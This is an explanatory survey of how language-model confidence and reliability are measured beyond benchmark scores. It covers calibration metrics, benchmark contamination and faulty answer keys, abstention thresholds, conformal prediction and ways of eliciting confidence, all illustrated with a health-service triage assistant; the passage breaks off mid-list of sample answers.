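# Calibration and robustness of language-model reasoning outside benchmarks

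## What calibration and robustness mean, and what a benchmark score leaves out

A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to a request. Many recent ones are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers and researchers mostly compare language models using benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with an agreed grading method, and the result is usually a single number, the share of correct answers.

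Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Robustness is stable performance when the task stays the same but its wording, format, tools or conditions change. A model can score well on a benchmark and be poor at both, so people who act on its answers need to know more than its score.

### A triage assistant

Suppose a health service puts an assistant on its website. Patients type in their symptoms, and the assistant either advises them (stay at home, see a doctor this week, call an ambulance) or refers the case to a clinician. The health service first tests the assistant on 1,000 past cases, requiring it to give advice on every one. The advice is right in 900 of them, so its accuracy is 90%. We can't tell from this average which 100 cases it got wrong or whether anyone could have spotted them.

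Suppose the assistant writes a probability next to each piece of advice, which researchers call verbalized confidence. The assistant is well calibrated if 80% of the advice it gives at 80% confidence is right, 95% of the advice it gives at 95% confidence is right, and so on. It is overconfident if its average confidence is higher than the share of its advice that is right.

Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. An assistant that writes "90%" next to every piece of advice is perfectly calibrated on these cases, but its confidence does not help a clinician decide whom to call back. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. If the assistant instead wrote 99% on the 900 right cases and 95% on the 100 wrong ones, it would be badly overconfident, but the health service could catch every error by referring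 everything below 97% to a clinician.

Referral is a form of abstention, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person instead of guessing. An assistant that referred everyone would never give bad advice, but it would save the clinicians no work.

The health service might also run the same 1,000 cases through the assistant ten times to measure consistency, which means getting the same result when the same task is repeated under the same conditions. One assistant with 90% accuracy is right about the same 900 patients every time and wrong about the other 100. Another is right about each patient nine times in ten, so whether a given patient is told to call an ambulance is partly luck. The first is more consistent, and its errors are easier to find and fix, though it fails the same 100 patients in every run.

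A model's reasoning is robust if it performs consistently when the input changes in ways that should make no difference. For example, a patient may write "tight chest" or "pressure on my chest", list symptoms in another order, or type on a phone with no punctuation. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) describes robustness problems as inconsistent performance across such minor variations.

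An accuracy of 90% does not show how good a model's calibration and discrimination are, how steady its answers are, or how sensitive they are to phrasing.

Grounding means basing an answer on documents, data or tool results supplied at the time of the question, such as the patient's record. A web search is an evidence tool, which returns information that may be wrong or irrelevant. A code interpreter, which runs small programs, is a verification tool because it returns a definite result that can be used to check a step. It will correctly compute a dose from a body weight, but the dose will still be wrong if the patient typed the wrong weight. An agent is an assistant that uses tools over many steps to complete a task, for example by reading the record, checking a guideline and booking the appointment.

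### What a typical benchmark assumes

Much of the evidence on medical models comes from MedQA, a multiple-choice benchmark built from questions for the United States medical licensing exam. Each question comes with a short written case that contains the information needed to answer it and little else. Patients describing their symptoms on a website often leave out information that matters and include details that don't.

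An exam question also has one correct answer, listed among the options. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, varied the number of options in MedQA and found that the accuracy of every model they tested fell as the options increased, so part of the score evidently came from the format. Triage has no list of options, and competent doctors may reasonably disagree about the answer.

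A benchmark that records one answer per question can report an average, but it can't distinguish an assistant that answers consistently from one whose answers vary between runs. Benchmarks also usually test models without a user, which can make a large difference to the results. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested models on ten medical scenarios. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

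The last assumption is that a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Guessing therefore always scores better on average than abstaining, since an assistant with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers who tune models to such tests are training them to bluff. Triage calls for the opposite incentive, because telling a patient with a heart attack to stay at home is far worse than making an unnecessary referral.

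### Test questions in the training data

Even a test that suits the task can give a misleading score if the model's training data included the test questions, or paraphrases, translations or discussions of them. This is called contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes. A developer may scrape the benchmark's files along with the rest of the web. Blog posts and teaching materials may paraphrase the problems. The example questions and answers that developers use in later training may resemble the test. And some developers deliberately add test items to the training data to raise their leaderboard rank. Filters that look for exact text will miss much of this.

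The best-known recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports in public software projects. A model has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI curated the set in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced the original human-written fix, or details of the task text, word for word on some tasks. GPT-5 could see the reference solutions, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. This is good evidence that the three models had already been exposed to some of the tasks, but it does not show how much the exposure raised their scores.

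*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) attempts that estimate for four base models (models after the first and largest stage of training, before developers tune them for use) on 20 benchmarks. The experimenters gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out the next questions in the test, in order and with their answers, none of which were in its input. It also reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. Across all runs, the continuations included 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, along with their reference solutions. When the experimenters marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four models to last.

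That correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some leaked items unaided. It cuts ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to under 4, which is not a sound measure of its programming ability. But the experimenters counted only word-for-word matches, so they missed leaked paraphrases. The true inflation could therefore be higher or lower than the 16.6 points. The spread between models matters more, because it means readers cannot discount all scores by a standard amount. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base lost only 1.5 and 1.3 points.

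The problem also affects later stages of training. On 9 of 63 tasks in the same work, the agent model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated requirements that appeared only in hidden tests, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, according to an automatic judge.

Contamination presumably makes calibration measurements unreliable too. A model that is 95% confident and 95% accurate on questions it has memorized looks well calibrated, but that is very weak evidence that its confidence will match its accuracy on a new patient.

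### Wrong answer keys

Benchmarks contain mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several models and checked by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the official one. One arithmetic problem states that you had 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags you have; the official answer was 2. In reading-comprehension tests, they found problems with up to 30% of the questions. In GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, faulty questions were more common than errors by leading models.

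Faulty questions caused some of the models' apparent errors, but once models reach 90 or 95% on a benchmark, the field tends to blame all the remaining errors on bad labels and move on to something harder. After Vendrow and colleagues had removed or corrected the bad items, no model of January 2025 got everything right on most of the fifteen tests. Most of those models, for example, failed a question that asked what "got full of ink" when someone stirred coffee with a pen. Those models are long superseded, but a test with 5% bad labels still cannot distinguish a system that errs once in a hundred cases from one that errs once in a thousand, and that difference matters a great deal in triage.

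Newer and more expensive benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That figure does not apply to the whole set, since the engineers reviewed only tasks that were hard for the model. Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so correct fixes failed. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Some of the faulty tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes pass.

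### A different mix of cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used on, and it can occur even when a benchmark is clean and correctly marked. Alaa and colleagues looked for it in MedQA by pairing each question with ten notes from a large hospital's records in which a doctor had settled on the same drug or diagnosis as the question's answer. Compared with the hospital notes, MedQA focused more on diagnosis and less on treatment, and its cases involved far fewer medical concepts.

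They then tested whether a model was more likely to be right on the real cases when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. GPT-4's accuracy on the real cases was 28% overall and 29% where it had answered the exam question correctly. For Llama 3, the figures were 48% and 56%. On this evidence, the exam result was nearly useless for predicting GPT-4's performance on similar patients, and only slightly useful for predicting Llama 3's.

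I would not lean on the exact numbers.

Both models date from before 2025, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and a shared drug or diagnosis is a rough sign that two cases are alike. Alaa and colleagues present the exercise as a proof of concept, but it does show that a hospital could run this check on any benchmark before trusting it.

### Whether the test measures what it claims

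Psychologists have long used the term construct validity for the degree to which a test score is evidence about the thing the test is meant to measure, such as intelligence, depression or, here, reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Keyword searches, followed by screening by a language model and then by people, narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scoring methods it used, and what its creators concluded.

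Almost every paper had a weakness in at least one of these areas. About 78% defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and 53% offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

A benchmark's choice of questions can make its score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The exam's writers pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score is a poor guide to how a model handles awkward numbers.

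The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately. A missing argument for validity does not prove that a test is invalid. According to the review, GSM8K is a generally sound test of grade-school mathematics, but problems arise when people cite it as evidence of general logical reasoning. The same problem arises when people cite a medical exam score as evidence that a model can triage patients.

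### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are still necessary. They are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and they let researchers compare two models on identical questions. Alaa and colleagues criticize benchmarks but expect them to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models, because most researchers cannot deploy a model in a hospital to test it. OpenAI says SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. Leakage evidently did not explain the scores of the two base models whose results barely changed after leaked items were removed.

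Several tests of reliability reuse existing benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues built theirs by cleaning old ones, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency, robustness and calibration on the tasks of two existing benchmarks. Evaluators can run a question ten times, reword it, or ask for a probability with the answer, so they can learn a good part of what the accuracy score omits from the same questions, though this takes more runs. It is harder to reproduce real patients and the local mix of cases in a fixed test.

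Before the health service lets its assistant advise anyone, it has to answer three questions. How should it assess the assistant's confidence, and is that confidence reliable enough to use in deciding which cases go to a clinician? What problems that the tests missed appear with real users, real documents and long tasks? How much do these answers change once the assistant can search, read the patient's record and run code?

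## Measuring calibration and deciding when to act on an answer

The health service can check its assistant's confidence if it knows, for each test case, what probability the assistant wrote and whether the advice was right. Most benchmarks already show whether each answer was right, and anyone can ask a model for a probability, but developers rarely publish the comparison. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. They offer this as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases.

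### Scoring ten answers

Suppose the assistant has advised ten patients, five at a confidence of 0.9 and five at 0.6.

| Patients | Confidence | Advice | Squared error per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.9 | right | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 |
| 6 and 7 | 0.6 | right | 0.16 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.6 | wrong | 0.36 |

Six of the ten answers are right, so accuracy is 0.6. Average confidence is 0.75, so the assistant is overconfident.

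Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by bin size. It is calculated as ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N)|aₖ − cₖ|, where N is the total number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those that are right, and cₖ is their average confidence. For example, if an assistant gives half its answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half at 0.6 confidence and gets 40% right, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.15. A reliability diagram plots aₖ against cₖ, and points below its diagonal indicate overconfidence.

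The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The ten squared errors in the table add up to 2.25, so the score is 0.225. In 1973, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) recounts, Murphy split the score into three parts. With a for overall accuracy, they are:

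Brier = Σ (nₖ/N)(cₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

The first term is calibration error, here 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.025. The second term, resolution, measures how far each bin's accuracy is from the overall accuracy. The bins are right 80% and 40% of the time, against 60% overall, so resolution is 0.04. It is subtracted because higher resolution is better. The last term is base uncertainty, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which depends only on how often the assistant is right. Together they give 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The split is exact here because every answer in a bin has the same confidence. Wider bins leave a small remainder.

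AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × ties) / all pairs

Six right answers and four wrong ones make 24 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2, and the two tie in 10. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it would be the same if the assistant had written 0.5 and 0.2 instead of 0.9 and 0.6.

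### Why the Brier score rewards honesty and ECE does not

Take a forecaster who believes that an answer has probability p of being right but reports q. By her own lights, her expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Her report doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when q equals p, so she does best by reporting exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

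ECE does not measure discrimination. If the assistant had given a confidence of 0.6 for all ten patients, its ECE would have been zero, because its overall accuracy is 0.6. The other measures would have been worse, with resolution falling to zero, AUROC falling to 0.5, and the Brier score rising from 0.225 to 0.24. The same thing can happen by accident on an easy test. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a model that is nearly always right can get a very low ECE by reporting high confidence on everything.

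Real measurements show the same conflict. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared several confidence signals on 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. Verbalized confidence, after recalibration, had an ECE of 0.037, while the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with each other had an ECE of 0.070. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171), so choosing a signal by its ECE would have meant picking the less useful one. The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and the verbalized confidence stayed close to that average.

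Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, conclude that developers should use calibration metrics only to check whether a system needs recalibrating, not to compare systems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want a calibration score beside every benchmark result. For a health service choosing between two assistants, Ferrer and Ramos have the better argument, because a proper score already penalizes miscalibration. Measuring calibration and resolution separately is still useful after the choice, because the health service can often fix poor calibration with a simple correction, while poor resolution means that the confidence contains little information.

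### Bins and small samples

ECE depends on how the evaluator draws the bins, and wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. If answers with 0.85 confidence are right 95% of the time and an equal number with 0.95 confidence are right 85% of the time, a bin that holds both has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.9, so it shows no calibration error.

Narrow bins have the opposite fault of overstating the error, because each one holds few answers. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant gives ten answers in a bin a confidence of 0.8. By luck it will sometimes get seven right, or ten. The gap between confidence and accuracy in that bin averages about 0.10, although the true gap is zero. With 1,000 answers it averages about 0.01. Since ECE adds up absolute gaps, the lucky and unlucky bins do not cancel. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error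 Estimation*, showed this by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier. With 200 cases and 15 bins of equal width, the usual procedure gave a large error. They found that bins with equal numbers of cases are less biased than bins of equal width, and that the best number of bins rises with the sample size. It should rise slowly, however. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to make it proportional to the cube root of the number of cases, so that eight times as many cases justify only twice as many bins.

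Language models tend to state their confidence in a few round numbers, which complicates binning. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's stated confidences clustered on values such as 90, 95 and 100. This left most bins empty, and moving from 10 bins to 20 changed the ECE by up to about 13% of its value. Giving each stated value its own bin makes more sense for such a model, provided there are enough answers at each value.

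Comparisons of expected calibration error (ECE) between methods on the same cases are more stable than the ECE values themselves. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) computed the ECE of one model's confidence under five binning rules and got values from 0.133 to 0.156, but two corrected versions of the confidence kept the same order under every rule. The difference between an ECE of 0.14 in one paper and 0.15 in another may well come only from the binning. Errors in the answer key also distort ECE, by making a model look more overconfident than it is.

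### The confidence at which to act

Suppose good advice costs nothing, an error costs L, and referring a patient to a clinician costs r. If the advice has probability p of being right, acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. Acting is cheaper than referring when (1 − p)L < r, which rearranges to

p > 1 − r/L

Under Chow's rule, a system acts on an answer only when the expected loss from an error is no greater than the loss from referring the question. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the rule to a 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer. If the loss is 100 for an error and 5 for a referral, the system acts only when the answer has at least a 0.95 probability of being correct.

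The rule works only if the stated confidence is close to the true probability. If an assistant states a confidence of 0.97, its advice passes the threshold, and the health service expects to lose 3 per patient by acting on it. If such advice is right only 85% of the time, the service loses an average of 15 per patient, three times what it would lose by referring every patient.

Errors also differ in severity. Suppose the assistant is 96% sure that a patient can stay at home. If the remaining 4% is the chance that he should see a doctor this week, and missing that carries a loss of 20, the expected loss is 0.8 and acting on the answer is fine. If the 4% is the chance of a heart attack, and missing one carries a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 40. The assistant's confidence is 96% in both cases, so it isn't enough to tell them apart. Ferrer and Ramos describe the general method, which is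 to obtain a probability for each possible condition, multiply it by the loss from each action under that condition, and choose the action with the lowest total.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can decide when to answer if they are told the penalty for being wrong. The prompts offered one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, with λ as high as 100. A model should then answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). This is the same threshold as before, because abstaining loses 1 point relative to a right answer and an error loses 1 + λ. At a penalty of 100 the threshold is 0.99, yet the models still answered almost every question. Explicitly instructing them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

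Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold outside the models, using the confidence each model had written. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, this improved the results of all ten models at penalties of 10 and above. Gemini-3-Flash, for instance, went from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. This improvement is a good reason to keep the decision in ordinary software, outside the model. But the models' confidence was so unreliable that, even with the threshold, all ten scored below zero, the score for abstaining on every question.

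### A change in the mix of cases

Calibration depends on both the model and the set of cases, so a calibrated model can become miscalibrated when the cases change. Suppose an assistant reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. At a clinic where 80% of cases are easy, it is right 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 90% of the time and is perfectly calibrated. At a second clinic, where only 30% are easy, it is right 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 77.5% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is now 0.125 instead of zero, although its accuracy on each kind of case is the same.

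Suppose an error costs 40 and a referral costs 5. The threshold for acting on an answer is then 0.875, and the assistant's 90% confidence always exceeds it. Acting on all its advice costs 4 per patient at the first clinic, slightly less than referring everyone, but 9 at the second. Raising the threshold above 0.9 would reduce the second clinic's cost to 5, but only by referring every patient, which would leave the assistant with no use. No threshold can separate easy cases from hard ones because the assistant has the same confidence for every patient, which is also why its AUROC was 0.5 at both clinics. The first clinic could have found this weakness in its own data by checking more than calibration.

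An assistant that stated 95% confidence on easy cases and 70% on hard ones would be calibrated at both clinics. With the same threshold, each clinic would act on the easy cases and refer the hard ones, at a cost of 2.6 per patient at the first and 4.1 at the second. Good discrimination therefore offers some protection against a change in the mix of easy and hard cases, but less if the second clinic's easy cases are harder for the assistant than the first's.

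A model's measured calibration can vary widely between question sets. In *Mind the Confidence Gap*, Chhikara (2025) tested the 2024 model GPT-4o on two sets of short factual questions. On the easier set, TriviaQA, it was right 90% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.07. On the harder set, SimpleQA, it was right 35% of the time and had an ECE of 0.45. A single calibration figure for GPT-4o would therefore mean very little without the name of the question set.

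### Risk–coverage curves

Often nobody can say how much harm an error would do, or managers disagree about it. A risk–coverage curve shows them the whole range of options. To plot it, the evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and gradually lowers a threshold. At each threshold, coverage is the share of cases the assistant answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

For the ten patients in the table, a threshold of 0.9 gives 50% coverage and 20% risk, and a threshold of 0.6 gives 100% coverage and 40% risk. If the costs are known, the average cost per patient at any point on the curve is

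coverage × risk × L + (1 − coverage) × r

With L = 20 and r = 5, the average loss is 8 if the health service lets the assistant answer everyone, 4.5 if it lets the assistant answer only the half of cases where it is more confident, and 5 if it refers everyone. With L = 100, those figures become 40, 12.5 and 5, so the health service should refer everyone and not use this assistant's advice at all.

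A lower risk-coverage curve is better, and the area under it is the usual single-number summary. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports risk at 80% and 90% coverage, which is more useful to a service that knows how many referrals its clinicians can handle. Accuracy on answered questions alone is a poor way to compare systems, because a system can raise it by answering fewer questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares methods at the same coverage. If an assistant has the same confidence on every case, its expected risk is the same at every level of coverage, because its confidence can't be used to choose which cases to answer.

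The curve requires only that confidence rank answers usefully, not that it be calibrated. But it does assume that future cases resemble the test cases. If they don't, what goes wrong depends on whether the health service keeps the confidence threshold or the coverage fixed. At the first clinic, the better of the two assistants above, which writes 95% or 70%, can answer the easy 80% of cases with a risk of 5%. If the second clinic keeps the same threshold, risk stays at 5%, but coverage drops to 30% and clinicians get 70% of the patients instead of 20%. If it keeps coverage at 80%, the assistant has to answer many hard cases and risk rises to about 21%.

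### Correcting the confidence

When a model's confidence is informative but too high, a developer can fit a correction on held-out cases, meaning cases that played no part in training. The usual methods work on log-odds. For a stated probability p, the log-odds are z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Platt scaling replaces p with

q = 1/(1 + e^−(Az + B))

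and chooses A and B so that the corrected probabilities fit the held-out results as well as possible. The measure of fit is normally the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which punishes confident errors very heavily. Temperature scaling has just one adjustable number, the temperature T, and divides the log-odds by it. A temperature above 1 pulls confidence toward 50%. At T = 2, a stated 97% becomes 85% and a stated 60% becomes 55%.

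That correction would fix the assistant that writes 0.97 and is right 85% of the time. Its corrected confidence would fall below the 0.95 threshold, so the health service would refer those patients. AUROC would not improve, because the correction doesn't change how the answers are ranked by confidence. An assistant that always writes 90% would still give the same number for every patient after any correction of this sort.

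*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) popularized temperature scaling, which cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible correction, with thousands of parameters, raised the same classifier's ECE to 25.5% because it fitted chance patterns in the held-out cases. More flexible corrections can also do worse on newer models. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, fitting a separate temperature for each group of cases cut average ECE from 0.143 to 0.073. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that fits a rising step function, cut it only to 0.108.

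All these methods assume that the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. Ferrer and Ramos warn that calibration seems to be more sensitive to a mismatch than discrimination is. A correction fitted at the clinic with 80% easy cases would leave "90%" unchanged, since it is accurate there, but that number would be wrong for patients at the second clinic. The second clinic could change 90% to 77.5% by refitting the correction on results from its own patients, but it would have to refit whenever the patients or the model changed.

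### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of a probability for a single answer, and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate.

Suppose the health service wants a hit rate of 90% and has 99 past cases with known answers. For each case, it computes a score for how badly the right answer fitted the assistant's output, such as 1 minus the probability the assistant gave to that answer. It takes the 90th smallest score as the cut-off. In general, with n cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off has rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new patient, the set contains every option whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 20%. If the assistant gives 55% to an ambulance, 35% to a doctor's appointment and 10% to staying at home, the set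 contains the ambulance and the appointment.

The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the assistant's probabilities are bad, but the sets are then too large to be useful.

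The 90% is an average over all patients. The hit rate could be 95% on easy cases and 70% on hard ones, and a clinic with more hard cases would then see the same fall to 77.5% as before. The 90% also does not apply separately to patients whose set has one option, so a health service that acts only on those sets cannot assume that 90% of that advice is right. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that no method can guarantee the exact rate for every kind of case without assumptions about the distribution.

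The guarantee can fail even if the patients stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, with a target hit rate of 90%. They varied two settings that operators often change, the numerical precision of the stored model and the temperature applied to its output probabilities. The hit rate averaged 90.2% when the settings matched those used to set the cut-off. When they differed, it averaged 63.9% and fell to 50.8% in the worst case. These drops are for one choice of deployment settings, and other combinations of model and benchmark lost much less. Still, an operator who changes the precision to save memory may not realize that a medical safety guarantee depends on it.

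The available repairs each require some knowledge of what has changed. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, and had better hit rates than the standard method on questions from unfamiliar subjects. Reweighting past cases does not help if the model itself has changed. To handle that problem, Doula and Mühlhäuser compute a cut-off under every setting the operator might use and adopt the most cautious one. The guarantee then holds for all of those settings, but the prediction sets are larger.

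### Long answers with many claims

Every formula so far requires an answer that is either right or wrong, but a page of advice about chest pain may contain ten claims, nine of them correct. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the page has only about a 60% chance of being free of errors. An assistant that writes "95% confident" at the bottom could be well calibrated about its individual claims but badly overconfident about the page, so the evaluator has to decide whether the number refers to each claim or to the whole page.

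One approach is to split an answer into claims and give each a confidence score. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes two versions: CLUE, which extracts the main concepts from an answer and estimates the uncertainty of each, and LUQ, which checks the consistency of long answers sentence by sentence. A reviewer can then look up the doubtful claims instead of rejecting the whole answer. The splitting and scoring usually require additional models, which adds computation, and there is no agreed size for a claim. "Take 300 mg of aspirin once a day" could be one claim or three. If only the dose is wrong, the accuracy is zero when the sentence counts as one claim and two thirds when it counts as three.

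Claims from the same answer also tend to be wrong together, since a mistaken diagnosis makes most of the advice that follows wrong. A test with 100 answers of ten claims each therefore contains much less information than 1,000 separate cases, and rare, severe errors need even larger samples. An average over claims also gives a wrong dose the same weight as a wrong date. For triage, it would make more sense to score the recommended action as one answer, using the costs above, and to use the scores of individual claims to direct the clinician's attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it an unsolved problem how to define confidence and correctness for open-ended text, and recommend that developers meanwhile publish calibration results for multiple-choice, short-answer, mathematics and programming tasks.

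## How a model's confidence is obtained, and why it is often too high

Before the health service can score or correct its assistant's confidence, it needs a number for that confidence. Four methods are common. The service can use the probabilities the model computes as it writes, ask the model to state a probability, ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, or use a small second model to estimate confidence from the first model's internal state. These methods often give different numbers for the same answer.

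### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. On a multiple-choice question, an evaluator can read the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" at the point where the model gives its answer. Suppose they are 0.60, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.20 is spread over other tokens. Dividing A's 0.60 by the four options' total of 0.80 gives a confidence of 0.75 in A.

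Reading a model's confidence from its token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, but the developer has to disclose those probabilities. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and could report token probabilities for only three.

Confidence is harder to obtain for free-text answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a sentence of 20 tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of only 0.36, even if every word is correct. Different wordings of the same answer also split its probability, so "Paracetamol" and "It's paracetamol" are each less likely than the answer they both give.

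A reasoning model's token probabilities can be high even when its reasoning is bad. If the written steps end with "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow. Michael and colleagues ran into this problem when they had planned to score token probabilities against the truth. In the three models they could check, token probabilities tended to be higher than the models' written confidence and were often slightly worse calibrated.

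### Verbalized confidence

The evaluator can also ask the model to state its confidence, which takes one extra line in the prompt and works with any model that accepts text. An early paper on this method, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023), studied models tuned on human feedback. In one of the strategies it tested, the model considered several candidate answers before giving its confidence.

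A model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates the rest of its text, and ordinary training does little to tie that number to the chance of being right. Stated confidence tends to cluster near the top of the scale. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers were also concentrated at high values.

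### Agreement among repeated samples

The third method samples several answers to the same question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measures confidence as the share of samples that give the same answer. It needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one.

For free text, the evaluator has to decide which answers are the same. Semantic entropy does this by grouping answers by meaning and then measuring how spread out the groups are. Its best-known version is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. Suppose a patient asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for a healthy adult, and five samples give these answers:

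1. "4 g"
2. "4,000 mg"
3. "Four grams in 24 hours"
4. "3 g"
5. "2 g"

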